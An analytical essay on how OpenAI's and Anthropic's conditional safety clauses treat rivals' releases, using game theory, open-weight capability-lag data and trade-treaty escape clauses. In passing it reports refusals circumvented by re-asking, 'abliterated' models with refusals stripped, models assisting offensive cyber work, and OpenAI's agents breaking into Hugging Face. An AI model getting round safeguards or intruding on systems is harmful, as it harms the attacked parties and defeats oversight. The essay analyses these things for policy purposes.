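Better evidence would prevent many false alarms, but two companies can agree on every fact about a rival's model and still disagree about whether a clause applies to it, because OpenAI and Anthropic leave most of the deciding terms undefined. The wording matters most once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that meets its threshold for automated AI research, since whether it must then delay depends on how it interprets the other terms in its scenarios.

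### Seven disputed expressions

In the table, the narrow reading of an expression covers fewer cases. The first four expressions come from OpenAI's downward clause or its announcement, and the other three from Anthropic's policy.

| Expression | Narrowest fair reading | Widest fair reading | Effect of the wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company about level with OpenAI | Anyone who builds a model with High capability | OpenAI may relax more often |
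| High-risk system | A model that clearly passes the threshold | A model that might pass it | OpenAI may relax more often |
| Release | Anyone can use the model | The rival's own staff use it | OpenAI may relax sooner |
| Comparable safeguards | The same measures as OpenAI's | Any measures that protect about as well | OpenAI may relax less often |
| Relevant competitor | The few leading American companies | Every company or state that may soon have such a model | Anthropic must delay less often |
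| Clear evidence | Inside information about every competitor | No public sign of a close competitor | Anthropic must delay more often |
| Significant lead | A year or more | Any lead longer than the delay that safety requires | Anthropic must delay more often |

If "frontier developer" is read widely, the number of companies that qualify will grow. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is measured against a fixed 2021 baseline, so as the technology spreads, companies well behind the leaders will come to have High models, and a careless release by any of them could be enough for OpenAI to relax its requirements. The narrow reading limits the clause to companies that OpenAI's response might influence.

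OpenAI's announcement refers to a "high-risk system", while its framework refers to High or Critical capability. These differ because a very capable model with strong filters and few users may pose little risk. OpenAI would also have trouble rating a rival's model. A model has High capability in AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI can estimate this effect on its own staff but would have to guess at the effect on a rival's staff.

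A rating may also remain unsettled. When Astra's did in August, OpenAI treated the doubt as a reason for more protection. It would be inconsistent to treat the same doubt about a rival's model as a reason to relax safeguards. The promise to "rigorously confirm" covers the whole situation, including the rival's capability, so the narrow reading fits the text better.

OpenAI compares a rival's safeguards with "the ones we have committed to", but it has committed to a result rather than to specific safeguards, and it warns readers not to treat its examples as a checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI accepts several kinds of protection, including refusals that are hard to trick, monitoring that catches misuse in time, and access only for trusted people. A rival that relied on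 monitoring where OpenAI relies on refusals might be just as careful, but nearly every rival would count as careless if only identical measures were comparable.

Most of Anthropic's rules require more of it when it counts fewer competitors. It then has fewer companies to rule out before it can claim a lead, fewer whose safety it must verify before matching them, and fewer careless ones to cite when arguing that its own models add little risk. General upleveling is the exception, because each additional competitor might have a better safeguard for Anthropic to copy.

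Clear evidence is hard to get because Anthropic would have to show that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Anthropic's test for such a model depends largely on how much AI has sped up a company's own progress, which outsiders cannot see. Even with Anthropic's unredacted figures, METR could not be sure. If clear evidence required that much information about every competitor, the duty to delay would never take effect.

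Whether a lead is significant depends partly on which competitors count. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and Amodei put their usual lead over Chinese models at a year or less, according to WPXI. Anthropic would almost never have a lead of a year. But if a lead is significant when it is longer than the necessary delay, three months would be enough for a delay of six weeks.

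Journalists have also simplified the condition. The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy refers to developing a model, not releasing it, so an unreleased model could also end Anthropic's duty to delay. Anthropic can still choose to pause after losing its lead.

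### Five hard cases

Suppose a rival lets only its own researchers use a High biology model, without any filters. The rival has developed the model but not released it, and development is enough to qualify under OpenAI's framework. However, for its own models, OpenAI promises only security controls during development, and safeguards against biological misuse only before external deployment. A rival with good security would be doing nothing that OpenAI has ruled out for itself, so OpenAI should not treat it as careless.

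For a model rated High for hacking, however, OpenAI promises safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, so a rival that skipped those safeguards could qualify without giving any customer access. Anthropic has also treated internal use as risky. It delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

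Limited-access releases are harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

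If a rival offered a model only to vetted customers, OpenAI could argue either way about whether this was a release. How well the rival vets those customers matters more, because OpenAI accepts restricted access as a safeguard in its own right. A model that answers dangerous questions from a few verified security researchers may be better protected than one that is open to everyone and refuses most of those questions. But OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to all approved customers of its programme within weeks, and if a rival kept widening its own programme, no particular day would mark the change from a trial to a release.

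In another case, a rival publishes good safeguards and outsiders soon find a way around them. The release does not qualify if OpenAI judges only what the rival put in place, but almost any release could eventually qualify if OpenAI judges whether the safeguards still work. When OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that one of its own safeguards is not working as expected, it checks the information and reviews whether its safeguards are sufficient. A rival deserves the same chance, so a jailbreak should count only if the rival fails to respond within a reasonable time.

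Two companies may also assign the same model different risk levels. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no row for cybersecurity, so a model that OpenAI would rate Critical for hacking might not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic still applies safeguards to such models. Johnson reported that it recently paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. If OpenAI relied on Anthropic's rating, no Anthropic release could trigger the clause for cybersecurity. If OpenAI relied on its own rating, it would have to assess a competitor's model from outside the company.

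Anthropic and OpenAI set different thresholds even for the same capability. One test for Anthropic's automated AI research threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or the development of a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose AI systems had tripled its pace of progress would pass Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed test.

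Suppose a state steals a rival's model weights and runs the model without filters. This raises the risk to the world as much as a careless release by the rival would, and that risk is the concern behind OpenAI's clause. But the rival did not release anything, and the thief may not be a frontier developer. The rival should count as careless only if its security was worse than what OpenAI has promised to maintain. Otherwise OpenAI would be responding to a crime against a careful company, and its response would not deter the thief.

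Theft could also end Anthropic's duty to delay. If a competitor stole Anthropic's own highly capable model, Anthropic might no longer believe it had a significant lead, and its own security failure would have released it from a safety commitment.

### Approaching a line without crossing it

These disputes make precise triggers attractive, but a rival can stay just short of meeting them. If only general availability counts as a release, a company can add customers group by group, or let its own AI agents do work for outsiders who have no direct access to the model. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes this technique as salami tactics, in which each step is too small to justify a response but enough steps leave little of the original commitment.

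If a clause defines a qualifying release vaguely, the developer decides whether a rival's release counts, and it usually stands to gain from the decision. OpenAI saves money if it finds that a rival is careless, and Anthropic saves money if it finds that it has no lead. A developer that overrates its own safeguards will sincerely but wrongly conclude that a rival's release qualifies. A company under pressure to launch could also judge the same kind of release acceptable one month and qualifying the next.

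A precise test does not help if nobody can check the facts, and outsiders cannot check a number like the one in Anthropic's doubling test. General availability makes a better bright-line test because anyone can see whether a rival's model is generally available.

### Separate readings of one event

Vague triggers also cause difficulty when several developers must interpret the same event. Suppose A and B can respond to each other with a head start of 0.25. As before, each gets 3 from mutual restraint, 0.75 from restraint alone, 2 from lone defection and 1 from mutual defection. A third company, C, then releases a poorly protected model that attracts some of their customers. This lowers each one's payoff from restraint by *c*, whatever the other does. The value of *c* could be negative if the release makes customers value careful companies more.

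If *c* is above 1, defection is better even if the other developer keeps its restraint. If *c* is below −0.25, restraint is better even if the other developer defects. Between those values, mutual restraint and mutual defection are both equilibria, provided that each developer knows *c* and knows that the other knows it.

Now suppose each developer makes its own estimate of *c*, accurate to within 0.1, and has no other information. A developer whose estimate is exactly 1 thinks there is an even chance that the other's estimate is higher, in which case the other will defect. At even odds, restraint is worth 0.875 (1.875 − 1) and defection is worth 1.5, so the developer defects. Each developer can work this out about the other, so one whose estimate is slightly below 1 also expects at least an even chance of defection, and defects too.

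The same reasoning carries the cutoff down until restraint and defection are equally good at even odds:

1.875 − *c* = 1.5, so *c* = 0.375.

At the other end, a developer with an estimate of −0.25 expects at least an even chance that its rival will show restraint, and repeating this reasoning raises the cutoff to 0.375 as well. Each developer therefore keeps its restraint if its estimate is below 0.375 and defects if it is above. The cutoff stays the same if the possible error shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001.

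If *c* is 0.7, mutual restraint would give each developer 2.3, and neither could gain by defecting alone. Both can estimate *c* almost exactly, yet both defect and get 1. But when *c* is 0.2, their separate estimates help by ruling out mutual defection, which would otherwise be possible.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme analysed situations like this in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). In a global game, players receive slightly different private information about the payoffs. Carlsson and van Damme showed that in games with two players and two actions, each player chooses the risk-dominant action, which is the one that would be best if the other player were equally likely to do either.

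Before C's release (*c* = 0), restraint is the safer choice only because A and B respond to each other quickly. With a head start of 0.45, the cutoff falls to −0.125, so both developers would defect even without a release by C, although mutual restraint would be stable if they shared the same information. A long detection lag and a vague trigger therefore make each other worse.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Global Games: Theory and Applications* (2003) explains that both outcomes become possible again if everyone sees the same public signal and it is precise enough compared with their private ones. For AI developers, an outside body could provide such a signal by announcing whether C's release qualifies. Announcing that it does not would help A and B keep their restraint together, but announcing that it does could prompt both to relax on the same day.

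### When almost certain is not enough

Developers might try to solve the problem by telling each other what they have found. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows how this can fail. Suppose developers A and B both want to delay training if a third company has stopped, but otherwise prefer to continue. The third company usually has not stopped. Only A can find out, and if it has, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

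If the head start is 0.45, a developer will show restraint only if it is at least about 69 percent sure that the other will too. If B receives no message, it assumes that the third company has not stopped, and continues. If A sends a message and receives no confirmation, either its message or B's reply was lost. The chance that A's message was lost is 50.25 percent, because a reply can be lost only if the message arrived. A is therefore less than 50 percent sure that B knows the third company has stopped. This is below the 69 percent it needs, so A continues as well.

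If B receives the message but no answer to its confirmation, A probably never got the confirmation and will continue, so B continues too. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so neither company delays even after 50 messages have arrived. Both know that the third company has stopped, and each knows that the other knows, but some doubt always remains at a further level of what each knows about the other's knowledge.

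Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way after a long exchange, and executives who had spoken by phone would probably delay. The result also depends on how much trust restraint requires. If the head start were 0.25, a developer would need to be only 20 percent sure of the other, so A could restrain itself after a single unanswered message, as long as it expected B to act on that message. The outcome of both this game and the previous one depends on whether a developer needs to be more than about 50 percent sure of the other, and with these payoffs it does if the head start is longer than 0.4. Public announcements also avoid the problem, since each company can see that the other has heard the same thing.

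### When vagueness is better

Anthropic argues that precise rules become outdated. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they could miss new dangers or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one first. It now finds fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid as well, and instead asks what a developer would have to argue. Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility may lead companies to disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually decide.

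Vague criteria are also harder to game. A company that knows exactly which test score counts can train or configure a model to stay just below it. OpenAI sets scores in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but its Safety Advisory Group decides from all the evidence whether it has. A rival's model that scored slightly below one of those marks could still be harmful.

Uncertainty about the line can also deter a rival from approaching it. Suppose a rival's safeguards are at level 10, and it gains 1 for each point it lowers them, down to a minimum of 6. If another developer responds, the rival loses a fixed amount. With a bright line, the other developer responds only if the rival falls below 8. With a vague line, the rival thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 10, so each point it drops adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a response.

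| Rival's loss from a response | Bright line at 8 | Vague line between 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rival drops to 8 | Rival stays at 10 |
| 3 | Rival drops to 8 | Rival drops to 6 |
| 1 | Rival drops to 6 | Rival drops to 6 |

The vague line works best when the response is severe, because even a small risk of triggering it outweighs the rival's gain. When the response is moderate, the rival takes the risk, and a bright line works better because the rival knows where it can safely stop. A bright line at 10 would prevent every slice, but the other developer would have to notice and respond to very small changes.

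A rival would probably find OpenAI's response mild, so keeping the clause vague does little to deter rivals. It also gives OpenAI more freedom to excuse itself. A clear definition of a qualifying release would work better, at least for what outsiders can see, such as whether a model is generally available and whether the rival has fixed a known failure.

The case for judgement is stronger for questions such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the right tests change and an outdated rule could leave a dangerous model without safeguards. But that argument supports judgement by someone who does not profit from the answer. Anthropic already requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. If it let such reviewers decide whether its lead was significant, it could keep the flexible wording without deciding for itself when it is excused from delay.

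## Developers outside the arrangement and open-weight releases

Even a precise definition of a qualifying release would not settle whose releases should count. OpenAI's downward clause applies to any other frontier developer, including one that has made no safety commitments. The hardest cases are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

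### A response that deters nobody

A threat works only on a rival that expects to lose if the other side carries it out. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector's payoff drops from 5 to 1 when the other developer responds. An open-weight developer has much less to lose, because it gains when people adopt its model and weaker filters at OpenAI hardly reduce adoption. Some users may have chosen the open model because OpenAI's refused their requests, and they might return if OpenAI refused less, but that loss is probably small.

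A developer that gains *G* by publishing a model, and would lose *D* if OpenAI responded, is deterred only if *mD* is greater than *G*, where *m* is the probability it assigns to a response. If *G* is 2 and *D* is 0.5, even a certain response does not deter it. An outsider that never adopted strong safeguards also has no restraint to abandon, so fear of a response was not holding it back.

Publishing the weights makes matters worse because nobody can undo it. A company that hosts its own model can still respond to pressure after the release by adding filters or withdrawing the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on unmonitored private systems. Pressure on the developer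 could then at most influence the next release.

A return rule would not help much either. If it restored the original safeguards only when the carelessly released model was no longer available, it would never take effect.

When the competitor is outside the arrangement, a downward clause can only spare a developer from keeping safeguards that have stopped working. But if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because of an outsider's release, its careful rivals inside the arrangement also face a less careful OpenAI, although none of them did anything wrong.

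### One careless developer and Anthropic's duty to match

Anthropic's scenario for careful competitors has the opposite problem, because an outsider can cancel a duty to do more. That duty holds only if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. If five such competitors each have an independent 90 percent chance of meeting that condition, the chance that all five meet it is about 59 percent. Adding a sixth with a 10 percent chance cuts it to about 6 percent.

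An open-weight developer would find the condition almost impossible to meet. Under Anthropic's standard for such models, it would have to show that its model was safe with the safeguards removed, whoever used it, even a leading state.

Whether such a developer counts depends on what "soon" means. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for a highly capable model. An open-weight developer four months behind would get there by about March 2027. If "soon" means within a year, that developer would count, and its carelessness would end Anthropic's duty to match the others. Anthropic also could not claim that no competitor will soon have such a model, so its duty to delay while in the lead would lapse too. If "soon" means within three months, the developer would not count in either scenario, and Anthropic's duties would depend only on the companies closest to it.

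A company can cross the threshold by doubling its own pace of AI progress. An open-weight developer with a model as good as Anthropic's but far fewer chips might not do so, and therefore might not count, even though anyone with enough computing power could use its model to speed up research.

Elsewhere in the same policy, outsiders are a reason for everyone else to improve security. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. This is a sensible response to a careless developer, but it is only a recommendation, whereas the scenario that an outsider can prevent from applying carries a commitment.

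### How far behind open-weight models are

If outsiders' releases count, how long a safeguard lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects its regular estimates of this lag in *Open-weight models*. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

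AISI looked only at cyberattacks. On 70 tasks that each required a specific skill, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

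| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It may mean that closed models have pulled ahead again in cybersecurity. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. But the two organisations used different tests, which may explain part of the difference.

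Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight. The analysis also notes that private benchmarks may be biased in the other direction, because testers may access open models through outside hosting companies that serve degraded versions.

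Even so, a lag of four to eight months is short enough that an outside developer's release could arguably entitle OpenAI to relax its safeguards for a new capability soon after adding them. If GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities amount to High capability in cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 may already have met OpenAI's trigger in June. OpenAI has not announced any adjustment, which suggests it is not eager to use the clause.

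The lag would protect OpenAI's newest models even less, because the High level covers a wide range of abilities. An outsider's model near the bottom of the range could trigger the clause for the whole capability area, including an OpenAI model near the top. The only remaining barrier would be OpenAI's condition that a relaxation must not meaningfully increase overall risk.

The clause's other conditions barely restrain OpenAI when the competing model is open-weight. When OpenAI tests a model whose weights it plans to release, its framework calls for fine-tuning the model first, since outsiders could do the same. By that standard, the refusals that developers train into open-weight models would barely count as safeguards, and nearly every such model with High capability would lack comparable safeguards. AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek's V4-Pro by asking again. The Decoder's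 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without objecting when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested it. OpenAI could stay "more protective" than developers like these with almost any filter.

### The marginal-risk argument, premise by premise

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports are both based on the idea that a developer adds little danger if other developers have already created the same danger.

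1. A model with the dangerous capability is already available without effective safeguards.
2. People who want to misuse the capability can use that model instead.
3. A careful developer's safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
4. Those safeguards are costly, since they turn away legitimate users and slow down releases.
5. The developer should therefore be free to relax them.

The second and third premises depend on two quantities. Let *s* be the share of would-be attackers who would switch to the other model if the careful developer turned them away, and let *e* be the harm they would do with it, as a fraction of the harm they would have done with the careful developer's model. The safeguards then still prevent a share of the harm equal to

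1 − *s* × *e*.

If everybody switches (*s* = 1) and the models are equally useful (*e* = 1), the safeguards prevent nothing. If *s* and *e* are both 0.9, the safeguards prevent 19 percent of the harm. If *s* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.6, they prevent 70 percent. The argument holds only if both numbers are close to 1.

Ease of use mainly affects *s*. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a hosting company willing to serve it, and many people who might ask a popular chatbot a dangerous question would not go to that trouble. A popular service also reaches far more people, so even a small share of its users can be many potential attackers.

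But the obstacles are shrinking. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. Third parties also distribute "abliterated" models, which have had their refusals removed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A determined attacker with some skill would probably switch to an open model, so *s* may be close to 1 for the people who matter most.

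The reply to the argument is therefore stronger on *e*. A model similar to last winter's best does not match today's. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

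Small differences in reliability also grow over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's simulation does, and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes the attack 52 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the completion rate falls to 19 percent. A real attacker could retry some steps, which would narrow the gap. Removing a model's refusals does not make up for missing ability either. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that it adds no new capability, and that perhaps nobody has checked the accuracy of the answers it unlocks.

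The third premise also omits timing. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period when defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A developer that relaxed its safeguards as soon as an outsider came close would shorten that period for the newest capabilities, which defenders have had the least time to prepare for.

The first premise holds better for some rivals than others. Anthropic limits its version of the argument to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. The risks from published weights fit that description because nobody can withdraw the weights. If a hosted model has poor filters, its developer could still fix them quickly, so the risk is avoidable. Amodei writes that whether anyone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. If that is right,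 a company that treats a rival's weak filters as permanent is giving up on improvements the rival could still make, perhaps under pressure from the company itself.

The argument is most convincing for an old capability that several open-weight models have long matched or exceeded. Strict filters on such a capability may inconvenience legitimate users while stopping hardly anybody. But that is a reason to review a specific filter, which OpenAI could do without a special clause and whether or not the outside developer had been careless.

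### Small increases that add up

Developers can each calculate their own added risk correctly and still expose the world to too much risk together. Suppose five developers each decide that they may relax their safeguards if this adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Each relaxation adds 0.2 points, so all five pass. Together they add 1 point, four times the limit. To keep the total within the limit, the developers would have to average no more than 0.05 points each, but no company is responsible for dividing up the total.

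Each successive relaxation also looks smaller if a developer compares it with the risk after the others have relaxed their standards. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and each relaxation adds 0.2 percentage points, the first raises the risk by a fifth, while the last, from 1.8 to 2 percent, raises it by only a ninth.

OpenAI's framework allows the baseline for judging safeguards to move, because its Safety Advisory Group weighs the risk from other companies' models. The baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous in the first place is fixed, both in OpenAI's High level for biology and in Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

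Adding up the increases assumes that each developer's model creates separate risks. If the same attackers would use whichever unprotected model they could find, a single such model might cause the total increase.

| Change in yearly risk, in percentage points | Separate risks | Same attackers |
|---|---|---|
| First developer to relax | +0.2 | +1 |
| Each of the next four | +0.2 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |
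| Developers that exceed the limit of 0.25 | None | Only the first |
| One of the five restores its safeguards | −0.2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, four of the five developers can truthfully claim that they added nothing to the risk. Each of the five can also truthfully claim that restoring its own safeguards would achieve nothing. The ratchet may therefore operate again, keeping all five where they are even though restoring their safeguards together would remove the whole risk.

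If the first developer published its weights, however, the others could no longer remove the risk even by acting together. The marginal-risk argument is then correct for that capability, and the harm was preventable only before the release.

Misalignment belongs in the left-hand column, and misuse falls somewhere between the two columns. Anthropic's rules at least require a Risk Report to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from others.

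### Open-weight developers and the charge of self-interest

Open-weight developers would dispute that publishing weights is careless in itself. AISI warns about the risks but also lists benefits. Organisations can run the models privately, adapt them and rely on them without the provider changing or withdrawing them, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

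The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* presents that view alongside a reply from Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who calls it overstated. He points out that an extortion gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital cannot. Epoch AI's tests give his position some support. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

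Open-weight developers do not all behave alike. In August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October Epoch AI was classifying it as an open-weight model, so the restriction seems to have been temporary, but it may have given defenders some of the time that AISI thinks they need. ByteDance, another Chinese developer, has set up a team to study the risks of more capable systems. A clause that treats every developer outside the arrangement as careless would therefore produce false alarms.

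Some critics suspect that the warnings about open models mainly protect the companies that issue them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, said that the leading developers' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that regulators should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the appeals for a slowdown "very suspicious" because they came as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She and von Thun accept that the companies' worries about safety are also genuine.

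The warnings have a clear commercial motive, but they may still be right. AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, found in tests that leading open-weight models had weak safeguards. The same tests are evidence against any claim that open-weight models have already caught up, which a company looking for an excuse to relax its standards might prefer to believe.

The charge is more damaging to agreements that exclude outside developers. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that coordination among the leading developers might count as restricting output and so break American competition law. Amodei has suggested an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks none is necessary. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and closed models.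 But OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits does not specify how anyone would enforce them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly cover only certain closed models so far, so they miss open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released.

A company that invoked a downward clause in response to an outsider would make the suspicion worse. It would be warning governments that open-weight models are too dangerous to publish while citing the same models as a reason to weaken its own filters.

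## Escape and withdrawal clauses in trade and arms control treaties

Governments made promises that depend on other parties' conduct long before AI developers did. Some treaties have an escape clause, which lets a state suspend an obligation for a while without leaving or breaking the treaty. Some have a withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave altogether. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites a study that found withdrawal clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties. Between 1945 and 2004, states withdrew 1,546 times from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations, but these withdrawals involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties.

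Negotiators have to decide how difficult to make it to use an escape clause or withdraw. If it is easy, states comply only while it suits them, but if it is hard, some refuse to join and others break the treaty when complying becomes more burdensome.

### Emergency barriers to trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 committed its members to limits on import barriers. Article XIX allowed a member to raise a barrier again if, because of unforeseen developments, imports caused or threatened serious injury to a domestic industry. Trade lawyers call such a barrier a safeguard, although it relaxes a commitment. A member could raise one even if the exporting countries had done nothing wrong, but it had to negotiate compensation with them, usually by lowering another barrier, or face equivalent barriers from them.

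Members invoked Article XIX only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001). They preferred easier measures, and by 2001 governments had used antidumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. These rules allow duties on goods that foreign firms sell for less than fair value, and because they treat the exporter as the wrongdoer, the importing country owes no compensation. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their own sales of cars, steel and semiconductors, according to the WTO. Exporters often accepted these "voluntary" restraints because scarcity let them charge more per item.

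When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT system in 1995, its Agreement on Safeguards banned such voluntary restraints and changed the conditions for using the escape clause. According to an Occidental College summary of the rules, a government must now hold a publicised investigation, which Article XIX had not required. It may restrict imports only as far as necessary to prevent or remedy the injury and help the industry adjust. If it uses a quota, it normally can't cut imports below their average over the last three representative years.

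The barrier must loosen gradually and normally end within four years. According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a government can extend it to eight years in total, or ten for a developing country, and must wait before protecting the same industry again. If imports rose in absolute terms, exporters generally cannot retaliate for the first three years. After that, the importing country owes them equivalent concessions. Negotiators delayed retaliation to encourage governments to use this clause instead of the less open alternatives.

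In March 2002 the United States invoked the escape clause in WTO rules to impose emergency tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel, planning to keep them for three years. The European Union and other exporters challenged the tariffs at the WTO, whose Appellate Body ruled in November 2003 that the United States had not shown that it met the conditions for using the clause. The European Union was preparing tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods, and the United States lifted its own in December, after less than two years.

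That route back has since become less reliable. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* reports that the Appellate Body has heard no appeal since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can therefore appeal to a body that cannot sit, although some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration instead.

### The price of an escape

Rosendorff and Milner explain why using an escape clause should carry a penalty. In their model, two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over trade barriers, and the temptation to defect varies with political pressure from domestic firms. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much either will face later. A government can keep its promise, defect, or use an escape clause, in which case it accepts a penalty and the other government does not retaliate.

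Suppose a government gains 1 by breaking the rules in an ordinary year and 6 in a year of strong pressure, and would lose 4 if the agreement ended for good.

| Price of escaping | Ordinary year | Year of strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Escapes | Escapes |
| 2 | Keeps its promise | Escapes, then returns |
| 8 | Keeps its promise | Leaves for good |

At a price of 0.5, the government escapes every year and the agreement achieves nothing. At a price of 8, escaping in a bad year would leave it 2 worse off than keeping its promise, but abandoning the agreement would leave it 2 better off. At a price of 2, it escapes in bad years and keeps its promise in ordinary ones. The example holds the value of the agreement fixed for simplicity, but in the model that value depends on the price of escape.

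No outside authority has to collect the payment for using an escape clause. A government that wants others to trust it again has a reason to pay publicly, so the international institution mainly has to report whether it paid. Escape clauses also make agreements easier to reach, because a government can sign without knowing how much pressure it will face.

Rosendorff and Milner find support for their argument in Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept participating currencies within agreed bands. As its members moved towards a single currency, they made the bands harder to adjust, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left. The record of GATT Article XIX also fits their claim that governments use escape clauses more often when the penalty for using them is small.

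However, compensation does not seem to have worked as the model predicts. Helfer reports research by Krzysztof Pelc, which found that compensation and retaliation under Article XIX had dwindled to a trivial role. Instead, governments increasingly had to prove that they needed the escape, and exporters could challenge the proof. Requiring evidence can therefore replace compensation, but only if someone other than the government claiming the escape can test it.

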